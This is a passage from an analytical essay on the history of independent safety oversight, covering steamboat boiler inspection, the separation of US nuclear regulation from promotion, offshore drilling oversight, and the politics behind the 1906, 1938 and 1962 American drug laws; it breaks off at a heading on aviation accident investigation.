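The two acts can't separate the effect of inspectors' independence from that of a reliable test. The 1838 act, under which owners paid the inspectors, had no detectable effect. The 1852 act put inspectors on government pay, and deaths fell by four fifths, but the same law also gave them a reliable test. Congress never tried salaried inspectors without a prescribed test, or owner-paid inspectors with one. The variable R represents the whole 1852 statute, including the licences and the rules on valves, water supply and iron.

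Langlois and colleagues particularly credit the hydrostatic tests. This is plausible given how boilers fail, but their equation cannot confirm it. To isolate the effect of who pays, researchers have to change the payer and keep the test the same, as economists have since done in an experiment with environmental auditors.

Salaries for inspectors and hydrostatic testing probably depended on each other. A legal requirement would not make an inspector test a boiler if he was already signing certificates without boarding the boat, and a salaried inspector without a pump still couldn't see a hidden crack.

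R also includes the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time. Around 1850 boats began to adopt clear glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads. They were also installing the "doctor pump", which kept supplying the boilers with water while a boat was at the dock, where most explosions happened. When Langlois and colleagues moved the start of the effect to 1848 or 1850, the effect was no longer significant, which makes it less likely that these inventions explain the whole fall. Moving the start to 1854 or 1856 gave a weaker but still significant result.

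A 1993 dissertation by David Denault, one of the paper's three authors, gives another reason for caution. It supplied the paper's accident data, but according to Bernhardt it concluded that nobody could show the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries, and it gave more credit to federal research on the strength of boilers. The joint paper by Langlois and colleagues finds a clear effect from the law but also suggests that research "may have been more significant" than regulation. Its equation contains no measure of research, so it cannot test that suggestion.

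Boats that carried no passengers stayed under the 1838 system for many years, so comparing them with passenger boats might help show the effect of the 1852 law. If their boilers improved less after 1852, more of the improvement in passenger boats could be credited to the law, although the effects of pay and testing would still be impossible to separate.

### How much of the delay ignorance explains

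Lack of knowledge is a stronger explanation for the delay in boiler inspection before 1836 than after. Until the Franklin Institute reported, a legislator could reasonably object that inspectors wouldn't know what to look for.

The right test had already been proposed. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended testing boilers under pressure, much as gunmakers tested barrels, but the state legislature ignored the recommendation. Bernhardt dates the inquiry to 1824, which would still put the recommendation 28 years before the federal requirement. France also used pressure tests. The Institute added good evidence that the test addressed a real cause of explosions.

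Scientific ignorance can therefore account for at most 29 of the 45 years between Fulton's first commercial trip and the Act of 1852. In the last 16, the evidence existed but had not convinced enough of the people who needed it, a problem much easier to fix than a lack of evidence. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from the Institute's work in a report with a print run of 10,000, and Langlois and colleagues see that year as a turning point in public understanding.

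The ignorance also need not have lasted 29 years. The experiments cost about $1,500 and took roughly six years, yet the government paid for none until 14 years after the first deadly explosion. Nothing in the accounts of Bache's apparatus suggests that it could not have been built before the 1830s. Much of the ignorance lasted because nobody with money had decided to fund the experiments.

Inspectors who are independent of boat owners can still enforce a bad technical idea, even one that came out of scientific research. In the 1850s the Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, which grew out of the Franklin Institute's work and used a melting alloy to warn of overheating. By 1855 hundreds of boats carried one. Many working engineers called it a "humbug" and complained that it interfered with their jobs. Bernhardt says it apparently did not work well, and inspectors had quietly abandoned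 it by the early 1860s.

The Act of 1852 partly addressed this problem. It required the supervising inspectors to collect evidence from experienced people on why boilers exploded and which safety devices worked, and it required the Treasury Secretary to report the results to Congress with recommendations for new rules. The inspectors of 1838 had no such duty. If Congress had given them one, they could have started gathering that evidence 14 years earlier, even without a reliable test of their own.

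## What happens when one body promotes and regulates a technology, shown by nuclear power

The United States had a licensing law for nuclear power before its first commercial station opened, but until 1975 the agency that issued the licences also had a legal duty to promote reactors. Governments often give one agency both jobs for the sensible reason that most of the people who understand a new technology's dangers are the ones developing it.

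### The Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to manage what was nearly a government monopoly on atomic technology, then used mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and directed the AEC to encourage them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history by the later regulator's historians, attributes this change more to the Cold War than to any need for electricity, because officials feared that the Soviet Union would build civilian reactors first. The Act also directed the AEC to protect the public from radiation, and the AEC continued its weapons programme.

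Electric utilities were interested but cautious, because reactors were expensive and nobody expected quick profits. The AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidise more research by the companies, and waive charges for the use of nuclear fuel for seven years. It was soon judging the safety of projects it was helping to pay for. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

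The AEC licensed a reactor in two steps. A company first needed a construction permit, which it could get while some safety questions remained open, and later an operating licence. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, each reviewed the application and sent recommendations to the commissioners. The panel made its own judgement of the reactor, but the commissioners made the decision and could approve a reactor against the panel's advice.

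Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, might have tempered the agency's enthusiasm, but the committee's Democratic majority thought the AEC was moving too slowly. In 1956 two committee members proposed a bill requiring the AEC to build six pilot plants itself, and it narrowly failed.

### The Fermi reactor permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the reactor later known as Fermi 1 on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The application was the first under the AEC's subsidy programme. The reactor was a fast breeder, designed to produce more fuel than it uses, and engineers had much less experience with this type than with water-cooled reactors. The advisory committee privately told the commissioners that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the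 public, and recommended more experiments.

The dispute became public in June, almost by accident. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted to show a House committee that private industry was making progress, so he said he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency was still deciding whether to permit the reactor. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisory committee's doubts. The Joint Committee asked for the report, but the AEC offered it only in confidence, and the Joint Committee refused that condition. The governor of Michigan asked too, and the AEC told him it would be inappropriate to disclose an internal document.

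On 2 August the commissioners approved a "conditional" construction permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit at that stage, but said that waiting for better assurance "might delay a very important program". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) says Strauss attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, but Walker and Wellock's dates place the ceremony six days after the permit. Strauss's mistake was promising to attend before the commissioners had made their decision.

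The permit was not plainly reckless, because the AEC's own staff thought the company's planned tests could answer the experts' questions, and the company had to answer them before it could run the reactor. But Vance had treated the progress of the AEC's development programme as a reason to relax a safety rule, which an agency with no programme to protect would not have had.

### Why Congress did not separate the jobs in 1957

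After the Fermi permit, the Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, had his staff study whether to split the promotion and regulation of nuclear power between two agencies. The staff advised against a split, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people.

The shortage was real, but waiting did not end it. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. When Congress finally created a separate regulator, it transferred the AEC's existing regulatory staff to the new agency. Congress could have done the same with the smaller staff of 1957, although few reactors needed regulating then and a separate agency might have looked extravagant.

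Anderson proposed three smaller reforms: giving the advisory committee a basis in law, making its reports on licensing cases public, and holding a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three. But Anderson attached them to a bill the AEC badly wanted, under which the government would insure reactor owners against large claims, and so the reforms passed in 1957. The advisory committee now had a much better claim to pass the publication test, one of the five tests of independence. The regulator did not pass the promotion test until 18 years later.

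### The emergency-cooling tests

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and if its cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. The AEC had relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactive material if that happened. In the late 1960s, utilities ordered reactors of 800 to 1,000 megawatts, when operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. An AEC task force concluded in 1967 that a melted core in a large reactor might break through the containment. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency system meant to flood the core with water.

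The AEC planned to test emergency cooling in a special reactor in Idaho. But it diverted money from that project and other safety research on ordinary reactors to develop the fast breeder. Its regulatory staff and the advisory committee objected, but the agency's promotional side controlled the research.

In preliminary experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a simulated core electrically, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water's path, and about 90% of it flowed out through the original break without reaching the core. The result cast doubt on the calculations engineers had used to predict that real emergency cooling systems would work. It did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and differed in other ways too.

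The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the AEC announced interim cooling standards, which it had decided on before its task force finished studying the problem. Critics wanted all 11 operating plants shut down. The AEC agreed to hold public hearings, which began in early 1972, took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The hearings exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts.

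The final rule made small but important changes to the interim standards, which had already forced some plants to run at lower power. So the episode is weak evidence that the dual mandate left reactors with bad rules, but strong evidence that it affected which safety research got funding and who heard about the results. The AEC could also be strict with the industry. In 1971 it proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests.

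Walker and Wellock credit the AEC with 20 years of conscientious regulation. They were historians at its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so they may be generous to the AEC's regulatory staff, many of whom became the new agency's first employees. Their evidence about the withheld reports and diverted money doesn't depend on that judgment.

### The separation of 1974

In October 1971, the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry groups that the agency would no longer fight their political battles and would act mainly as "a referee serving the public interest". This sharp break with the past rested on his own judgement, and the next chairman could have reversed it because the AEC still had a duty to promote nuclear power.

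People who hoped for fewer reactors and people who hoped for more both supported separate agencies for promoting and regulating nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Nixon, facing the oil embargo of 1973–74, wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations described the AEC's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished" in its report on the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). In 1969, regulation received $9 million, or 3.8%, of the $239 million the AEC budgeted for developing and regulating civilian reactors. Its share rose to 14% by 1974. The committee also noted that the development side managed the safety research. It wanted the new regulator to have its own researchers so that it would not still depend on the promoters for evidence.

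President Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). A separate agency took over energy research and development. Under the Act (U.S. Congress, 1974), the President appointed the NRC's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party. Members served five-year terms and could have no other job, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC got its own research office, and other federal agencies had to provide the research services it needed, at the NRC's expense.

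An early NRC decision suggests that the change mattered. In January 1979 the agency withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a reactor safety study that the AEC had commissioned in 1972. The final report, published in 1975, found the risk of a severe accident very small compared with the risks from fires, dam failures or air crashes, but critics complained that the data did not support the summary's comparisons.

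Two months later about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut the emergency cooling water to a trickle. The containment held and very little radioactivity escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. The NRC had been free of promotional duties for four years, which removed one reason to ignore such evidence, but it had still paid too little attention to small faults of this kind.

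### Japan kept the arrangement until Fukushima

Japan had still not copied the American separation of 1975 when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan also had a Nuclear Safety Commission outside that ministry, in the Cabinet Office, but its members could only advise, like the American reactor experts of 1956.

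In December 2011, Parliament appointed a commission to investigate, the first independent commission it had chartered, according to the commission's own summary, NAIIC (2012). Its ten members, who included a seismologist, two doctors and a local resident, held 900 hours of hearings. They found that the relationship between NISA and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Capture means a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the panel's conclusion that the people responsible had "effectively betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents".

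Three other inquiries examined the accident, including one by TEPCO, and each of the four investigating bodies suspected that the others would be biased. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a scholarly comparison, finds that the inquiries mostly agreed, although TEPCO's differed on some points. They identified weak regulatory oversight, poor preparation and the lack of a safety culture. The finding of weak oversight is more credible because the investigators agreed despite distrusting each other.

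The Japanese case does not establish why oversight was weak, because NISA, the nuclear regulator, had a dual mandate in law and was also captured by the industry in practice. Either can happen without the other. A company as powerful as TEPCO might have dominated a regulator in any ministry, although a ministry that wanted more nuclear power had little reason to resist.

In August 2011 the government announced that it would merge NISA with the Nuclear Safety Commission and put the new agency under the Environment Ministry. The final design went further by making the regulator a commission of five members, whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. This commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in September 2012. It is attached to the Environment Ministry, so the ministry that promotes nuclear power no longer has authority over it. Japan's first commercial power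 reactor started up in 1966, so the delay was 46 years, compared with 18 in the United States.

### Offshore drilling and the case against a simple explanation

American offshore drilling seems to be a third example. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 revenue, leasing and safety each had their own agency.

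The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) raises the question of whether an earlier separation would have reduced the risk. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan made the most thorough attempt to answer it. In his dissertation *Structured to Fail?* (2012), which he later turned into a book, he first looked for a general pattern among 144 federal agencies. He used scores from a White House programme in which budget officials and the agencies together rated how well government programmes performed between 2002 and 2008.

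Regulators that also did other kinds of work achieved fewer of their goals, even after accounting for funding, political preferences and policy area. Their employees were less sure how their work related to the agency's goals, which explained part of the gap. The scores measure whether agencies met their stated goals, not whether they prevented accidents. Agencies with several jobs may also have harder ones, and this kind of comparison can't fully rule that out. Even so, the result supports distrust of dual mandates, on average.

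Carrigan's study of MMS supports them much less. Before 1982, two other agencies in the department shared the work, but one neglected revenue collection and the two failed to coordinate offshore leasing and regulation. The government created MMS partly to fix those problems. Inside MMS, the revenue staff and the offshore staff worked almost entirely apart, and Carrigan found little sign in budgets or congressional hearings that one group's work had crowded out the other's. Collecting money from oil companies was therefore probably not what weakened safety regulation.

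Leasing was different, because the people who promoted offshore development worked closely with those who regulated it. Carrigan accepts that this could let development override safety, but he attributes the agency's priorities mainly to politicians and the public, who wanted more domestic oil. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post on the spill, similarly argues that MMS approved permits quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. That argument draws on an interview with the former head of the agency's Gulf office, who had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) blames MMS for failing to restrain BP, the company that leased the rig. Both accounts could be right, since an agency may regulate badly because the politicians above it prefer that.

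*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) helps to explain why the nuclear and oil cases differ. It finds that agencies with several programmes struggle mainly when they have to support and restrain the same target. The AEC did both when it subsidised and licensed the Fermi reactor. The leasing side of MMS had a similar conflict, but an agency can collect revenue from an oil company without wanting its rigs to be less safe.

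Separating promotion from regulation also has drawbacks. Carrigan and Poole (2015) point out that a combined agency can share information and avoid duplicated work. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but left it there after the Fed's defenders argued that supervising banks gave the Fed information it needed to manage the economy.

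If Carrigan is right about MMS, moving the regulator to a new agency would not have been enough, because Congress would still have controlled its budget and could have pressed it to approve drilling. The AEC had a similar problem with the Joint Committee. A dual mandate probably makes regulation worse when the regulator has to both help and restrain the same companies, but ending the dual mandate still leaves the regulator exposed to politicians who want the industry to grow.

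### How separation can come undone

The NRC now faces that pressure. It survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s, and no law has since given it back a duty to promote nuclear power. But its formal separation from the promoters protects it less than it once did.

In May 2025 President Trump's executive order "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission" directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale, with proposed rules due within nine months and final rules by November 2026. On 14 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had chaired the NRC until that January. He was the first sitting commissioner to be dismissed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. At the time, the 1974 act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and Supreme Court precedent still supported such limits.

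That precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to protect members of independent commissions since 1935. The Court overruled it on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. The vote was 6–3, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the President can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. In a separate decision the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence.

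Although the case did not concern the NRC, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the ruling probably covers other commissions that use executive power, for example by issuing binding regulations and deciding cases. The NRC does both. If the ruling applies to it, the commissioners have lost their protection against dismissal even though Congress has not repealed the clause that provides it. The NRC would then do worse than at any time since 1975 on the first of the five tests, who can dismiss the examiner.

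The dual mandate has in effect reappeared one level higher, in the administration, which wants to expand the country's reactor fleet and can now probably remove commissioners who it thinks are in the way. Supporters of the ruling can reply that the change makes regulators more accountable, because voters choose the President but not the commissioners. That is a good argument for letting elected officials decide how much risk the country should accept, but a weaker one for letting them influence whether a particular reactor meets the standard.

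Nobody yet knows how the changes will affect safety. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues review five decades of attempts to reform the NRC and find that the current reforms have made it more efficient. They also warn that badly targeted changes could damage public confidence, which the AEC lost when it hid its cooling tests.

The ruling may matter less for bodies that only investigate accidents and publish recommendations. They don't write binding rules or decide licence applications, so Congress has a stronger case for protecting their members from dismissal.

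## Why legislatures wait for disasters, shown by American drug law

A legislature can know about a danger and have a bill ready, yet not pass it for years. Congress passed its main acts on medicines in 1906, 1938 and 1962. Each time, reformers had pressed for a law for years before a scandal or disaster helped them get it passed.

### Why safety bills stall

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains part of the delay. A drug company facing an expensive new rule has a lot to lose, so it pays for lobbyists. The rule only slightly lowers a patient's risk of being poisoned, and she benefits whether or not she writes to her senator, so she usually doesn't write.

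The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that a law that imposes costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits over everyone else usually needs an entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of the unorganised majority and makes it embarrassing to oppose. Melnick (2011) recalls in *Power to the People or to the Professionals* that studies of American agencies in the 1970s and 1980s found such entrepreneurs playing a key role in Congress, usually with help from public interest groups and the press.

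John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that the problems that worry people, the proposals that specialists draft and the political mood develop separately, and that a law becomes likely when they come together. A focusing event, such as a crash or an epidemic, can bring them together. Birkland (2018) thinks Kingdon defined "focusing event" too broadly and prefers to keep the term for sudden, unpredictable events. In an earlier paper, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. So people still have to argue about what the deaths mean, even though the deaths may get their attention.

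### The act of 1906

Between 1879 and 1906, members of Congress introduced more than 100 food and drug bills, and nearly all failed. The Senate passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in February 1906, a few days before the publication of *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meatpacking plants. The novel's main effect was therefore probably on the House, and the act became law that June. The novel was about meat, and the rules on medicines passed partly because they were in the same bill as the rules on food.

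The politics of 1906 fit Olson's account only loosely, because business was divided. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) tests three explanations for the law: that it served the public, that industry captured it, and that officials and journalists manipulated information to get it passed. The paper concludes that all three played a part. Some producers wanted federal rules that would handicap their rivals. Popular magazines also campaigned hard for the law, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history by Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the 1906 act's replacement.

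The act did not require anyone to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. A company could even sell a lethal drug if the label was accurate and the drug matched its own stated strength. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who led the campaign for the act, expected his staff to test products and explain any violations to the makers, who would then correct them (Junod, 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*).

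In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 did not cover false claims to cure disease. Congress responded in 1912 by banning claims that were "false and fraudulent", so the government had to prove that the seller intended to deceive as well as that the claim was false. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics, went on trial under this rule and won. The extract itself was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

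### Five years of a stalled bill

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, organised a group to write a new law. Most of its members were lawyers from his department or staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the department. Their bill covered cosmetics and advertising as well as food and drugs, and it let the government act against any drug that was dangerous when people used it as the label directed. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill that June, though he later admitted that he had not read all of it.

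Cavers's account of what followed almost illustrates Olson's theory. Food and drug firms were so widespread that every House member had an affected business in his district. Newspapers feared losing advertising. The *New York Times* apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. President Roosevelt supported the bill but never made it a priority. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it assembled what a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors", an exhibit of harmful and fraudulent products that the existing law could not properly control.

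Each industry fought over the clause that affected it most. The makers of Vicks and Listerine wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a misbranded product in many places at once. Senators from North Carolina and Missouri, where the two companies were based, led the attack on that power, and the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict it in 1935. Apple growers, who sprayed their trees with lead arsenate, wanted courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on poison residues.

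Some of the opposition came from inside the government, which Olson's theory doesn't predict. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already had some authority over advertising and lobbied hard to keep it. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA part of that authority, and the bill did not pass in that Congress.

The bill still had a chance. Cavers thought that most of the industry expected some law to pass and wanted mainly to weaken it, because the industry might lose the public's trust if it defeated the bill outright. He called himself a biased judge, but the record supports him on this point. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, and only the House still had to act.

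### What the 1937 deaths changed

In the summer of 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's taste, look and smell, but not its safety. It shipped 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", and more than 100 people died, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article from the FDA's magazine.

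Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the rest of the elixir. In South Carolina, one of them found a bottle on a dead man's grave, where his family had put it with his other medicines. The searchers recovered all but about six gallons. The FDA had the authority to seize the drug because its label was false. An "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

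Cavers writes that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even under the bill that was already pending in Congress. That bill would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug without having to argue that the name "elixir" was misleading, but only once the drug was on sale. The drafters had not proposed that companies get permission before selling drugs. Cavers believed that Congress would not have accepted a general licensing system, and he doubted that the science was ready for one.

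After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman each introduced a bill requiring a safety review before sale, and Chapman's version went into the final act. The maker of a new drug now had to send the government its safety tests, the drug's composition and its manufacturing method. It could start selling after 60 days unless officials objected or took more time, up to 180 days from the application. This power was much stronger than any in the 1933 bill.

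The older disputes continued after the deaths. The FTC's supporters won the dispute over advertising in March 1938, five months after the poisonings. That spring the apple growers persuaded a House committee to let any federal district court block a new regulation. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, said he would rather keep the 1906 law than accept that clause. Negotiators softened it, and on 25 June Roosevelt signed the act, which did not require drugs to be effective.

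### How far tragedy explains the 1938 act

Scholars often explain laws of this kind by saying that a disaster angers the public, which then forces politicians to act. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) presents this explanation as a rival to the theory of regulatory capture and examines it through the 1938 act.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Daniel Carpenter argues that the 1938 law owed much to the agency and its allies in Congress, who shaped how people understood the deaths, and not only to the catastrophe itself. Summarising the evidence in a review of the book for Asterisk, a former FDA employee writes that the poisonings at first received limited news coverage. The reviewer links this to the race of many of the victims, who were mostly black men. Public sympathy grew after an official report highlighted the death of a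 young white girl.

Ballentine describes many of the victims as children with sore throats, so the accounts differ on who died, but they agree that the girl, Joan Nidiffer, was important. Her mother had written to Roosevelt, and the Agriculture Secretary included the letter and a photograph in a report to Congress. The report presented the deaths as avoidable and the law as inadequate, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*.

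Carpenter is right that officials had to turn the deaths into an argument for a particular law. But the FDA had been using people's injuries to argue for a new law since 1933, including in an exhibit, without getting its bill passed. Its publicity skills were much the same in 1936 as in 1937. The difference in 1937 was that a single product killed more than 100 people within weeks, and a laboratory could easily show that it was poisonous.

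Other drugs had killed people without leading to a law. In 1937 Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained about dinitrophenol, a recent drug that had caused many deaths and cases of blindness and was still causing them. He also listed cinchophen, a painkiller that destroyed the liver, and preparations containing radium. Those harms came gradually, and the victims were harder to count than one company's bottles.

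The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a law will follow. The Spectator (1962) observed that the elixir killed far fewer people than the London smog of 1952, which caused about 4,000 deaths before Britain passed its Clean Air Act. Lecture slides on Birkland's research, from MIT OpenCourseWare, describe a model in which the attention a disaster receives depends on media coverage and the mobilisation of interested groups as well as the damage. The slides report that the model explains attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes, because earthquakes involve more politics.

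Even without the deaths, Congress would probably have passed some law, perhaps a year or two later than the 1938 act, since the Senate had already passed a bill. But that law seems much less likely to have included the safety review.

### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

The next reform began in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired a subcommittee on monopolies, opened hearings on the high price of drugs and the length of their patents. Witnesses also described extravagant advertising and medicines of doubtful value. The FDA helped draft a bill, but by 1962 it was at risk of failing.

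Meanwhile, thousands of babies in other countries were being born with severe deformities after their mothers took thalidomide, a sedative. The drug was not on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published an article about her by Morton Mintz. Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked him the story, and Carpenter calls the leak "carefully timed". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August and signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October.

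The amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. A company could no longer start selling a drug because the FDA had let a deadline pass. The FDA gained more control over manufacturing and clinical trials, and patients in trials now had to give informed consent. The agency also took over regulation of prescription drug advertising, recovering part of the authority it had lost to the FTC in 1938. Kefauver did not get the patent limits he had wanted.

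The main reform, requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so proving that would not have protected any babies. The existing safety review had already kept it off the American market. The stricter rules on trials were more relevant, since the manufacturer had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental product. Congress required proof of effectiveness mainly because that proposal was in the bill when the public became frightened.

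Kingdon's theory predicts this, because it holds that a disaster gives an advantage to whoever has a proposal ready. It fits 1962 very well but 1938 only in part, because Congress added the 1938 safety review after the deaths. Even then, Congress had officials who knew the subject and a long bill it could attach the new section to. Reformers are therefore wise to draft early, though the law they get may not deal with the disaster that got it passed.

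Critics of the FDA see the same sequence as a fault. The Independent Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, argues that successive crises gave the agency powers that became the starting point for further growth. This is a reasonable worry about hastily written laws, but it is less persuasive for 1962, when the most important new requirement addressed a real problem that had little to do with the crisis. According to an FDA brochure, experts who later examined the medicines introduced between 1938 and 1962 found that about 40% did not work. The victims of an ineffective drug appear to die of their disease, so a legislature that waits for a visible disaster can overlook this kind of harm indefinitely.

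### How independent the resulting examiner is

Congress had made the FDA a strong examiner, but the agency depended on the companies' own tests for evidence. The 1962 amendments kept this arrangement, although trials became larger and more demanding. The company still generally designs the trials, pays for them and chooses the researchers, so the FDA does poorly on the criterion of access to evidence.

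To compensate, the FDA requires companies to hand over large amounts of internal documentation and runs its own analysis of their data, which sometimes contradicts their conclusions, according to the AI Now Institute's study of the agency. It also prepares much of this material for public release, so the company under review cannot veto publication.

The FDA's conflict between regulating products and promoting them eased when it left the Department of Agriculture in 1940. In 1933 Tugwell had lowered the permitted amount of lead arsenate on fruit, but Wallace, whose department also looked after farmers, raised it again when apple growers protested. The FDA now belongs to a health department that has no duty to promote drug sales. Drug companies cannot appoint or dismiss the FDA's head, but the President can. The reviewer in Asterisk describes political appointees overruling the agency's staff.

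The most disputed of the five tests is about pay. In 1992 the FDA was short of money and under pressure to work faster, so Congress let it charge companies a fee for reviewing their applications, with deadlines for the reviews. Unlike the boat owners who paid inspectors under the 1838 steamboat law, these companies cannot choose their reviewers or take their applications to a more lenient agency. But the FDA now depends partly on the industry's money.

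The FDA's staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, and the Asterisk reviewer, who used to work at the agency, credits the fees with quicker reviews and more thorough factory inspections. New drugs once reached Europe well before the United States, but that gap has closed. The reviewer concedes that the money did not help the agency notice problems sooner after approval. In 2004 it was slow to act on the mounting evidence against the painkiller Vioxx.

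Carpenter and his colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and found that the first group had more safety problems once on the market. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that they also checked whether these drugs had been riskier from the start. The drugs were no more likely to be the first of their kind, to have needed an outside advisory review, or to treat conditions that put many people in hospital. The researchers concluded that the user-fee law had harmed the FDA's decisions, but the FDA disputed the study.

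If the study is right, reviewers under time pressure approved some drugs that needed a longer look, which is evidence against the deadlines more than against the fees. Every drug in the comparison went through an agency that took industry money, so the study cannot show whether the source of the money affected anyone's judgement. An FDA funded entirely by Congress might make the same mistakes if it had to meet the same deadlines.

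## How accident investigation was separated from aviation regulation

Legislatures usually create an independent examiner only after an existing overseer has failed in public. Waiting for that failure adds years to the time already taken to establish any oversight. The process is unusually well documented in American aviation because the country went through it twice. Congress took crash investigation away from the Commerce Department in 1938, President Roosevelt gave it to the airlines' regulator in 1940, and investigation was not fully separated from regulation until 1975.

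### Secret findings

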